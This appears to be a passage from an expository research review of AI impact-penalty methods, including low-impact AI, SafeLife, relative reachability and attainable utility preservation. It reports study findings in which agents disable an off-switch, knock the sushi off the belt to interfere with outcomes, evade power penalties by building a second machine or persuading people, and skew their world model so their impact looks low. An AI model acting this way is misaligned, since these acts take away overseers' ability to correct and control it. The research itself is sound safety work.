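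Taking the largest difference has a drawback when the list is long, because each exact combination of values then has a tiny probability. Suppose the future is equally likely to be any of 1,000 combinations without the AI, and any of 1,000 others with it. The two futures never coincide, yet $R$ is only 0.001. The formula is therefore much better at detecting an AI that steers the world into one planned state than one that starts a war with an unpredictable result. Adding up the differences instead would fix this, since half their sum is 1 in the example. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for such changes, saying that "softer" versions of the formula could work too.

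### Importance and undetectability

Another of their measures uses a large set of utility functions, each scoring worlds by something people might care about. The penalty is the largest difference that knowing whether the AI is on could make to the expected score on any of these functions, whatever other facts are known. This measure tracks what matters to people more closely, but somebody has to choose the functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI or another superintelligence could select a set likely to include everything humans really care about, which would leave the hardest part of the problem to an AI.

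They also consider treating an AI as low-impact if its effects are undetectable. If a man lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of him remains, his impact was probably small. Similarly, an ideal reasoner could examine the world 50 years from now and try to work out whether anyone had switched the AI on. The reasoner might always succeed given all the evidence, so the measure is the share of the evidence it needs before one answer is ten times as probable as the other. An AI that changes little leaves few clues, so the penalty must be smaller when the reasoner needs a larger share.

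People can suffer harm that statistics do not reveal. Among 10,000 neighbors with a 2% background risk, about 200 would develop cancer without the landfill, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the landfill caused ten more cases, an observer with only the totals could not tell that it had caused any. An ideal reasoner would have far more information, but a real AI has to guess what that reasoner would conclude.

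### The breakfast that decides an election

Suppose an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob. The election is so close that this one vote makes Alice the winner.

The choice of breakfast had a large effect, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to call it high-impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung an election that close. They therefore count only changes that the AI can predict. If it has no idea how apricots affect this voter, it gives Alice a 50% chance with or without the breakfast, and the penalty for that variable is zero. If it tampers with the voting machines and raises her chance to 99%, the difference in probability is 0.49.

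This rule makes sense for guiding choices. An AI that cannot tell which breakfast favors which candidate cannot choose a more neutral one, so penalizing the result would not improve its choice. Negligence law has a similar limit. Mr Grieves lost his claim over depression because his employer could not have foreseen it. This comparison is an inference, and the two rules differ in whose foresight matters. Judges ask what a reasonable employer would have foreseen, whereas $R$ depends on what this particular AI predicts.

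### Agents that predict badly and agents that predict well

Armstrong and Levinstein consider poor prediction helpful. If an AI cannot forecast a chaotic variable, the two probabilities will be close together, and the penalty will fall mainly on large, deliberate changes. This works for minor effects, such as changes in what people eat for breakfast. But an AI that ran the landfill with no model of groundwater would predict the same cancer rate whether or not it dumped solvents, so it would receive no penalty for the dumping. The proven-hazard requirement in monitoring claims similarly benefits defendants when a substance's dangers are unknown.

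Naiff and Goel point out that an agent using its own model of the world to judge its impact has an incentive to change the model until its impact looks low. They think this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a model that underestimates the agent's impact also frees it to pursue its goals in the real world.

Better prediction causes the opposite problem. An AI that understood the voter perfectly might know that apricots will elect Alice and that Bob would have won without the breakfast. Serving apricots would then shift Alice's chance of winning from 0 to 100%. To keep its penalty low, the AI would have to serve biscuits, and so choose breakfast with the election in mind. Only the AI's knowledge differs between the two cases. The neighbors' 1% added risk of cancer likewise depended on whether anyone had discovered the gene.

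Every movement affects the weather, so Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent that predicts very well in a chaotic world would see large consequences in everything it could do, and the penalty would lead it to do nothing. If the designers lower the penalty's weight until the agent acts, it may no longer avoid causing a hurricane, because the penalty does not distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather. Measuring impact on broader variables helps less than one might hope, since the weather is itself a broad variable. Limiting the agent's foresight would not solve the problem either, because the agent needs foresight to avoid doing damage.

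Lindner and colleagues think the problem is less serious if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have sensitive effects, because the agent can do its ordinary work without such actions. They rely on the deviation measure to separate harmful effects from harmless ones. Naiff and Goel reach a similar conclusion from an example of Armstrong's, in which an AI calculates that its work has tipped the Earth very slightly off balance and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

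### A vase that might break anyway

Even an agent with perfect probabilities can get the wrong penalty if the designers compare single outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vase has a 2% chance of breaking if the agent idles and a 3% chance if it acts. The action adds 0.01. The designers simulate the future once with the action and once without it, and they charge 1 if the vase breaks in one simulation but not in the other. The outcomes differ with probability

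$$0.03 \times 0.98 + 0.97 \times 0.02 = 0.0488$$

which is almost five times the true shift. An action with no effect leaves the chance at 2% in both simulations, and it still costs $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0392$ on average. About four fifths of the penalty for acting is therefore noise.

Idling gets the same penalty as any other action with no effect, so the noise doesn't change the agent's choice among these actions. But it can change the agent's choices if the agent can also stand guard over the vase and cut the chance of breaking to zero.

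| What the agent does | Chance that the vase breaks | Average penalty from single outcomes | Penalty from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idles | 2% | 0.0392 | 0 |
| Acts | 3% | 0.0488 | 0.01 |
| Guards the vase | 0% | 0.0200 | 0.02 |

When the penalty compares single outcomes, guarding the vase gets the lowest penalty, so the agent has a reason to give up its task and protect the vase unasked. With a higher background risk, the penalty can even fall when the agent makes the vase more likely to break. If the vase has a 60% chance of breaking anyway, an action with no effect gets a penalty of 0.48, and one that raises the chance to 70% gets 0.46.

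Running more pairs of simulations does not help, because the average settles at 0.0488. The designers have to average the outcomes on each side before taking the difference, which gives $0.03 - 0.02 = 0.01$ for acting and exactly zero for an action with no effect. Epidemiologists do the same when they compare the cancer rates of exposed and unexposed groups instead of comparing individuals.

The formula for $R$ averages first and then compares, since it subtracts probabilities. Naiff and Goel's review gives a version of the coarse-grained measure that averages the distances instead, and this version would produce the vase error if the designers sampled the two states independently. Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities that already average over every outside disturbance, but in 2021 they knew of no penalty that did so.

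Another remedy is to use the same gusts of wind in both simulations. If acting only adds ways for the vase to break, the outcomes then differ in exactly 1% of runs. In a chaotic world, though, the action soon changes the wind, and the paired runs come to differ almost as much as independent ones.

### Changes for the better

Comparing probabilities still gives the guard a penalty of 0.02, because $R$ counts any change in risk, including a reduction. Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that this could be a serious drawback. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser that could deflect it. They suggest switching on two AIs, each calculating one coordinate of the target. Each has to keep its impact low only on the assumption that the other is off, in which case the laser will miss whatever coordinate it gives. This would fail if either AI could detect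 that the other was running.

A simpler approach charges only for added risk, as tort law does. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) applies insurance mathematics to agents that send emails, make payments or change databases. Before each action, a program compares the possible losses from the action with those from a safe default that a contract fixes in advance. For sending an email, the default is to save a draft. The agent pays the difference as a toll, or nothing if the action lowers the risk. If the toll is too large for the agent's remaining budget, the program blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person.

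For a vase worth $100, with the average loss as the measure of risk, the toll for acting would be $1, and guarding the vase would be free. A toll of that kind is in effect proportional liability that the agent pays at the moment of exposure, though this is an inference from the formula. Chen's preferred measure gives more weight to large losses:

$$\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\gamma L}\right]$$

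Here $L$ is the loss and $\gamma$ sets how cautious the measure is. With $\gamma = 0.05$ per dollar, the penalty for acting rises to about $6.34. An action with no effect still has a penalty of zero.

Chen also proves that an agent cannot lower its total toll by splitting one risky action into many small ones. The toll for each step is the increase in a running total, so the tolls add up to the same amount however the agent divides the action. This addresses the worry about small risks only while the agent stays within an area of activity where somebody can see and add up everything it does. The agent could still spread its actions over several accounts or work through other agents. Armstrong and Levinstein saw a similar danger that many low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. The paper gives proofs but no experiments, and it leaves estimating the losses to simulators or other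 models.

### SafeLife and its thousand samples

Designers rarely know probabilities such as 2% and 3%, so they estimate them from samples. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) does this in a test of side effects. The benchmark is a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each square is alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three living neighbors comes to life, and a living square dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. Patterns can stay still, alternate between shapes, move across the grid or grow chaotically.

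In SafeLife, an agent moves around a grid and earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red patterns. The grid also has green patterns that earn no points and are easy to destroy. Wainwright and Eckersley use the green patterns to measure side effects. An agent that learned to leave them alone would do so without any instruction about them.

Some boards contain spawners, which randomly create new living cells next to themselves. Two runs of such a board without an agent will end differently. There is no single outcome that would have happened without the agent, so a comparison with the final board from just one run would repeat the vase error.

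Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compare whole distributions. When the agent finishes, a program runs the board for 1,000 more steps and records every state. It does the same for a copy of the board on which no agent acted. The method assumes that undisturbed boards are roughly ergodic, meaning the states one board passes through over time are a fair sample of the states it could have been in. This is reasonable on a small grid, where patterns either settle down or keep changing on a timescale much shorter than 1,000 steps.

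The program then works out the density of each kind of cell on each square. A square that held a yellow cell in 300 of the 1,000 states has a yellow density of 0.3. The deviation is the earth-mover distance between the two sets of densities, which is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other. Moving a whole cell by $k$ squares takes $\tanh(k/5)$ units of work, which is about 0.2 for one square, 0.76 for five and almost 1 for the full width of the board. Adding or removing a cell takes 1 unit. Shifting a pattern one square to the left therefore adds much less to the deviation than destroying it.

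On boards without randomness, an agent that touches nothing scores exactly zero. On boards with spawners, the two samples differ by chance, and the score is roughly 10% of the average number of random cells, so a region that averages 50 yellow cells has a noise floor of about 5. The floor shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of sampled states, so halving it takes 4,000 states and cutting it to 1% of the average takes 100,000. An effect on yellow cells has to exceed this floor to be detected, much as a monitoring claimant in Pennsylvania has to show exposure above normal background.

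The vase measurement is also noisy. With 1,000 independent samples on each side, an action with no effect would score about 0.005 on average, which is far better than 0.0392 but still half of the 0.01 that the designers want to detect. With 100,000 samples, the error falls to about 0.0005.

Average densities don't show which events happen together. If ten vases each have a 50% chance of breaking, the densities are the same whether the vases all break together or each breaks independently. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula would distinguish the two cases because it compares whole lists of values.

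SafeLife's score also misses some risks that the agent creates, because the program samples only what follows one actual run. If an agent leaves a gap in the fence around a spawner, and new growth escapes and ruins a green pattern in one run out of ten, the other nine runs will show little or no damage. The risk appears only in the average over repeated runs, so on any single run the agent is penalized when the harm happens, not when the agent creates the danger. This is an inference from the sampling method.

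### What the first agents did

The benchmark has three kinds of test. Some boards are static, so the agent causes every change to a green pattern. Others contain spawners behind fences. In the third kind, the agent only has to reach the exit, and it can walk through either fragile green patterns that flicker in a regular cycle or random yellow growth that repairs itself. A safe agent should take the yellow route, although the immediate effects of the two routes look much the same.

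Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents on points alone and others with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the start of the game. They did not train on the 1,000-state score because that would have shown only that agents can learn to do well on the score they are trained on, and because computing it requires a full simulation of the board. The results below are averages over 100 boards, each played ten times. The measures run from 0 to about 1.

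| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Task completed | Damage to green cells | Change in yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, static board | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | None present |
| Build, static board | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | None present |
| Remove, static board | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | None present |
| Remove, static board | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | None present |
| Build, with spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
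| Build, with spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Remove, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove, with spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

On static boards, the penalty reduced the damage with a modest loss of points, though the agents were still far from safe. Doubling the penalty cut the damage further, to 0.13 and 0.10, but the agents completed much less of their tasks.

On boards with spawners, an agent that never touched a yellow cell would still score about 0.09 in the yellow column, which is the noise floor. On the removal task, a penalty of only 0.5 raised the score to 0.91. New yellow cells kept appearing, and the agent destroyed them because each one counted as a change from the starting state. The penalty used the wrong baseline, so the agent learned to stop things that would have happened anyway, as the guard does with the vase.

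The navigation boards were the hardest. Without a penalty, the agent reached the exit 64% of the time and did 0.62 of the possible damage to green patterns. A penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate to 6.7% and left the damage at 0.65. The agents struggled partly because they had no memory and got stuck in loops.

A later penalty did much better on random boards. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) penalized the agent for changes in how well it could pursue a second, unrelated goal. On the building task with spawners, their agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty, while an agent with the starting-state penalty usually earned nothing. They tested each agent on the same eight boards they had trained it on.

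## Penalizing lost options: relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

Armstrong and Levinstein compare descriptions of the world, but penalties like the one that did well on SafeLife's random boards compare what the agent could still do. Under these penalties, breaking a vase counts because the agent can no longer fill it with flowers or move it to a shelf. Researchers developed the two main versions in 2018 and 2019. Relative reachability came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and attainable utility preservation came from Oregon State University and Berkeley.

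### What the agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability, a number between 0 and 1 for how surely and how quickly the agent could get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is at most 1 and gives slower routes less weight when it is below 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance outcomes, and the maximum is taken over policies. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is the probability of ever getting to the state, however long it takes.

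The simplest penalty of this kind is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting from the actual state $s_t$ to the baseline state $s'_t$. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent cannot go back, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking another 99. Relative reachability averages the loss over all states instead:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

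$S$ is the set of all states and $|S|$ is their number. For each state $s$, the formula takes the reachability of $s$ from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the agent's actual state. Taking the maximum with 0 excludes any state that has become easier to reach.

Suppose there is no discounting and a world has ten vases, each whole or broken, which gives it 1,024 states. The agent can reach all of these states while every vase is whole. If it breaks one vase, it loses the 512 states in which that vase is whole, half the total, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. By this arithmetic, the penalty grows with the damage, but so slowly after the first few vases that an agent which has broken nine has little reason to spare the last.

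### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures in gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. Two of the grids contain a conveyor belt and show why the choice of baseline matters.

In the first, the belt carries a dish of sushi toward a customer. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the sushi is uneaten, the agent is penalized once the customer eats, because it can no longer reach any state that contains the dish. To avoid the penalty, it knocks the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference. The agents that destroyed new yellow cells in SafeLife were also interfering.

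The inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal.

In the second gridworld, a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation, and the agent may be penalized for it at every later step. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior known as offsetting.

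The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner's group proposed, compares the actual state with what would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent receives one penalty, when it takes the vase off the belt and earns the reward. After that, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

All of these baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the stepwise baseline would not penalize the car for spilling coffee on the seats. Lindner and colleagues consider designing a safe default for such tasks an open problem.

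### A vase that breaks later

Now suppose the agent takes a vase from a table and puts it *on* the belt. One step later the vase is still whole and the agent could still take it off, so it has lost no option. Two steps later the vase falls. By then the stepwise baseline also starts with the vase on the belt, so the vase breaks whether or not the agent acts at that step, and the agent never receives a penalty.

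Latent disease has the same structure, although neither research group draws the comparison. On the day of the exposure, nobody is ill. When the cancer appears decades later, nothing the polluter does that week affects it. A rule that counts only what the latest action changed would record no loss on either day.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this with inaction rollouts. After each action, a program simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and compares them. If the agent has just put a vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first future but not in the second, so the agent pays at once. In the penalty, a single value $V_x$, such as the reachability of state $x$, gives way to a weighted average over the whole simulated future:

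$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x\left(s_{t+k}\right)$$

Here $s_{t+k}$ is the state after the agent has idled for $k$ steps. The weights add up to 1 and shrink as $k$ grows. If an option worth 1 disappears after $k$ steps, the penalty is $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 0.98 for a vase that breaks in two steps and 0.37 for one that breaks in a hundred. If each step were a day, a cancer that appeared after twenty years would add practically nothing to the penalty. Turner's group looked only nine steps ahead, which saves computation but misses anything that happens later. The discount and the cut-off therefore work rather like a statute of repose, which runs from the act and ends liability whether or not the harm has appeared.

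The published program also assumes a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Once the agent has moved from one state to another, the program assumes it can always do so again. If a robot has once carried a vase safely across an icy yard, the program treats the crossing as certain to succeed, even if the vase would break on three trips out of ten. The formula for $R$ averages over chance, but the program does not, so it penalizes the robot if the vase breaks but never for taking the risk of crossing the ice.

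### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. They expect designers to make mistakes in the reward and correct them later, and a correction is useless if the agent has already wrecked the equipment it would need. The agent should therefore keep its ability to pursue the right goal, even though nobody has yet told it what that is. Their proposal is to have it keep its ability to pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary reward functions. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

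$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

Here $R_i$ is one of the auxiliary goals and $\varnothing$ is the action that does nothing. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the reward the agent could expect under goal $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then did its best for that goal. This attainable utility is the agent's prospect under a goal it is not actually pursuing. The full reward is

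$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\text{Scale}(s)$ is the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, the agent's total prospects if it does nothing now. Dividing by it turns the penalty into a fraction. If two auxiliary goals are worth 60 and 40 after idling, and 54 and 42 after some action, the penalty is 6 plus 2 and the fraction is 8%. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the experiments, the agent loses about 0.05.

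Relative reachability is nearly a special case of attainable utility preservation, with one auxiliary goal for each state. The main difference is that attainable utility preservation takes absolute values, so it penalizes gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because designers may need to switch the agent off to correct it. A switched-off agent can't pursue any goals, so disabling the switch improves its prospects on every goal compared with doing nothing. If only losses counted, the agent would face no penalty for disabling the switch.

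The penalty can still miss this gain when effects are delayed. At a discount factor of 0.996, an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now. If the agent does nothing now, the goal is still worth 249, because the agent can disable the switch at the next step. The difference is 1, so the penalty is tiny. Comparing the values after an inaction rollout gives a difference close to 250, because the agent is running in one future and off in the other.

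### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents for 10,000 rounds with Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. They tried every combination of baseline and measure with eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300, kept the best weight for each combination, and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one.

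In the sushi world, agents penalized with relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty. With the other baselines, they scored close to 1. In the vase world, under the inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt whenever the penalty counted all changes. It did not do this under relative reachability if the penalty counted only decreases in reachability and ignored how long states took to reach, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, the agent kept the vase safe under every measure.

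In a third grid, a crate blocked the way, and the shortest route pushed it permanently into a corner. Only the simplest penalty failed to prevent this. The longer route, which pushed the crate aside, also made the starting state unreachable because the agent ended up on the other side of the crate. Both routes therefore received the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds and 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals. Agents earned 1 point for finishing the task and lost 2 points for causing the side effect, but they were not shown the deduction. The researchers then changed one design choice at a time.

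| Agent | Crate pushed into a corner | Person in the way | Off-switch | Vase put back on the belt | Pallet moving toward a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline with rollouts | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The same without rollouts | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The same, counting only decreases | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
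| The same with the inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The same with the starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

These results reflect the design choices more than the difference between the two measures. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted every change, and in the DeepMind experiments the two measures behaved much alike under the same baseline. In the off-switch test, Krakovna and colleagues also found that the agent disabled the switch when only decreases were penalized, but not when all changes were. They had results there only for the starting-state and inaction baselines, because their recursive rollouts need a deterministic environment and the off-switch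 environment is not deterministic.

The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In the DeepMind runs, this baseline kept the agent from disabling the switch, but in Turner's it did so only when $\lambda$ exceeded 1. The most likely reason is that the DeepMind researchers could choose weights up to 300, though neither paper tests this.

Counting every change discourages improvements, as Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty does, and in Turner's grids it penalized the agent heavily for finishing the task. The round ended when the agent reached the goal, so the agent could pursue nothing else and received the full penalty of $\lambda$. Its reward for success was $1 - \lambda$, or 0.33 at the default $\lambda$, and with $\lambda$ above 1 it never finished.

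Random goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough on the crate grid. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the chances of achieving different goals rise and fall together, just as going for a hike delays most other plans. But these worlds are small, so almost any irreversible change makes a noticeable share of the states unreachable.

Relative reachability is harder to scale than attainable utility preservation because it needs a value for every pair of states, and a board of 100 squares, each alive or dead, has about $10^{30}$ states. Attainable utility preservation needs only one learned function for each auxiliary goal. In December 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley thought that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. Six months later, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks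 with just one randomly generated auxiliary goal. The agents completed the tasks and avoided many side effects, with what the researchers call modest overhead. They still did some damage on the spawner boards, so preserving the ability to pursue one random goal helped protect the rest of the board, but not completely.

### The open door

The shopping robot from the start of the report shows a weakness of the stepwise baseline, even with rollouts. When the robot opens the door, the rollout includes the wind breaking the vase, so the robot receives a penalty. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the robot did nothing, so the broken vase becomes the baseline and the robot gains nothing by closing the door. If the penalty counts all changes, closing the door adds a penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. This last point follows from the formula, but neither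 group mentions it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use this example to argue for running the baseline from the start of the task. They also replace the penalty with a reward for keeping later tasks possible. After the current task, the agent may receive an unknown new one in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase. The extra reward is

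$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta \, D \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i,\, N'_i)}\right]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, which in the experiments was the same for every possible goal state. $N_i$ is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's actual state, and $N'_i$ is the number from the state that doing nothing would have produced. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter, and $D$ adjusts for whether the current task has ended. Because the formula uses the larger of the two step counts, the agent gets no credit for a task that doing nothing would have made impossible, so it has no reason to save the sushi, which nobody could have used later anyway.

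They define an agent as having an incentive to interfere if some policy would earn more than the baseline policy when the agent receives only the extra reward and no task reward. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in a deterministic world, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

The proof fails in a random world. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a future task takes one step or three, with equal probability, from the state that inaction would produce. An agent that does nothing is scored on the slower of two independent draws, which is three steps three times out of four, for a value of about 0.77. An agent that interferes so that the task always takes one step gets about 0.81. This is the same error as comparing single outcomes for the vase that might break anyway. The researchers left the random case to future work.

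In the experiments, the exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects wherever the researchers could run it. It ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A version that estimated the values with a small neural network could run on that puzzle, but it caused about one side effect per round, while an agent with no extra reward caused three. In the sushi world, the network version interfered in 5% of rounds, compared with 64% without the baseline.

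Starting the baseline at the beginning gives the agent a reason to offset its effects again. This is good when it closes the door it opened, but bad when it puts the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues would keep the vase off the belt by rewarding every state in which the task is done. Lindner and colleagues object that such states can have side effects of their own, and that some tasks have no finishing point. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to resist shutdown. Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that lets the agent undo the means to its goal, such as the open door, but not the consequences of reaching it, such as the safe vase. This requires a causal map of the task, and nobody has shown how to draw one for tasks without a clear end.

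Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a short window and offsets only within it. Undoing something long afterward can harm people who have come to rely on it.

### Charging before or after the outcome

The two methods also differ in when they account for chance. Relative reachability compares states the agent has already reached, so it applies after the outcome is settled. Attainable utility preservation compares $Q$-values, which average over the action's possible outcomes.

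Suppose an action is equally likely to raise the value of some goal from 0.5 to 0.6 or to lower it to 0.4, and doing nothing leaves it at 0.5. For attainable utility preservation, the expected value after the action is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$$

and the penalty is $|0.5 - 0.5| = 0$. If a program instead waited for the outcome and took the absolute difference each time, it would charge 0.1 in both cases and 0.1 on average. Relative reachability, which ignores gains, would charge 0.1 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.05.

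The first method would also give no penalty to a gamble that took the value to 1 or to 0 with equal probability, because it offsets a possible gain against a possible loss, whatever their size. When the value can move in only one direction, the methods give the same penalty on average and differ only in when they apply it. Payment at exposure differs from the present-injury rule in the same way, though this parallel is an inference.

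Both methods count some risks, because a state the agent has reached can itself be dangerous. If the agent has contaminated an aquifer and cannot clean it up, states in which the neighbors stay healthy are already less likely to be reachable. But if the agent could still remove the danger, neither method counts it without a rollout, because both assume that the agent will later pursue each option as well as it can. For example, a landfill operator who could still dig up the drums would have lost no options so far.

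Neither group tested its method in an environment with random outcomes. Turner and colleagues proved that their learning method converges if the learning rate, the weight the agent gives to each new experience, shrinks over time. In the experiments they set it to 1, so each new outcome replaced the old estimate. This causes no problem when outcomes never vary, but if they were random, the estimates would jump around instead of settling at the average.

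### Whose options

All these formulas measure the agent's own options. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical, meaning that they depend on which agent they are applied to. In *Dryden*, the platinum workers won because they had lost the ability to do their own jobs. An agent that sensitized them would be penalized only because the agent itself could no longer bring about a world in which they did those jobs.

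An action that preserves a robot's options often preserves its owner's too, but not always. Suppose a household robot changes the locks and keeps the only key. The robot can still bring about every state it could before, including the one in which the owner is at home, so relative reachability penalizes it very little. But the owner can now get in only if the robot agrees. Attainable utility preservation might do better here, because it penalizes gains in the robot's power as well as losses, and the robot has gained power over the house.

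Turner and colleagues measure the agent's own abilities because they want designers to be able to redirect it, and designers can tell the agent to do anything it is still able to do. This reasoning holds only while the agent obeys them, and it leaves out everything people do for themselves.

An agent can also get around the limit on gaining power. Naiff and Goel, drawing on work by Armstrong, describe an agent that builds a second machine outside its control. The second machine gains the power, and the first agent's prospects barely change. Persuading a person to act for it would work the same way. A penalty on losses is harder to evade directly, but an agent that has become powerful can do great damage and still keep all its options. A measure of the state of the world, like Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables, does not depend on which machine did the damage.

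### Which changes are bad

Lindner and colleagues extend the lesson of the chemical plant to these measures, none of which can separate good changes from bad ones unless somebody supplies a notion of value. If an AI system running a factory found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, a penalty on impact would discourage the system from using it. Designers can build value into the formulas by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what they care about, but they then have to describe those goals correctly for every situation.

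Suppose the world of ten vases has an eleventh feature, whether a certain person is alive. When every vase is whole, killing that person makes half of all states unreachable, and so does breaking a vase, so relative reachability gives each a penalty of 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues recognized that people value some states far more than others, and suggested learning a weight for each state from human feedback. With weights, the measure could penalize the death as heavily as it deserves, but only because people had said how bad it was.

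Turner and colleagues would reply that the agent needs no such guidance if most goals become easier or harder to achieve together. That is plausible for breaking a factory's only machine, which hurts nearly every plan. It is much less plausible for low doses of a carcinogen, which affect almost no plans except those of the people who fall ill.

Naiff and Goel have a better reply. They accept that value is needed but argue that impact is easier to learn. Designers can err on the side of caution, because an agent that overestimates its impact merely does less. They can also use rough proxies, such as whether the moon disappears, which would matter mostly because of its effects on other things. People also agree more about whether a change is large than about whether it is good. In Naiff and Goel's example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. When people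 disagree, designers can count an action as impactful if anyone thinks it is.

The reply is convincing for large events and less so for small risks. The justices in *Buckley* could not agree on whether a healthy worker whose risk of death had risen by a few percentage points was entitled to tests. If the penalty counted everything that any one person minds, almost every action would have an impact, and the agent would do nothing.

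Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare what an agent achieves with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, and score both by the designer's true preferences. An agent that does worse than this baseline is detrimental. To judge how bad it is, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In their gridworld example, the baseline is worth about 7.8 and the second point 0, so an agent that achieved 3.9 would have undone half of the good that people had built up. A robot that breaks a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. The measure is based on what matters to people rather than on what the agent can do, but it is a tool for analysis, since it assumes preferences that the designer has not had time to write down.

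### Language-model agents

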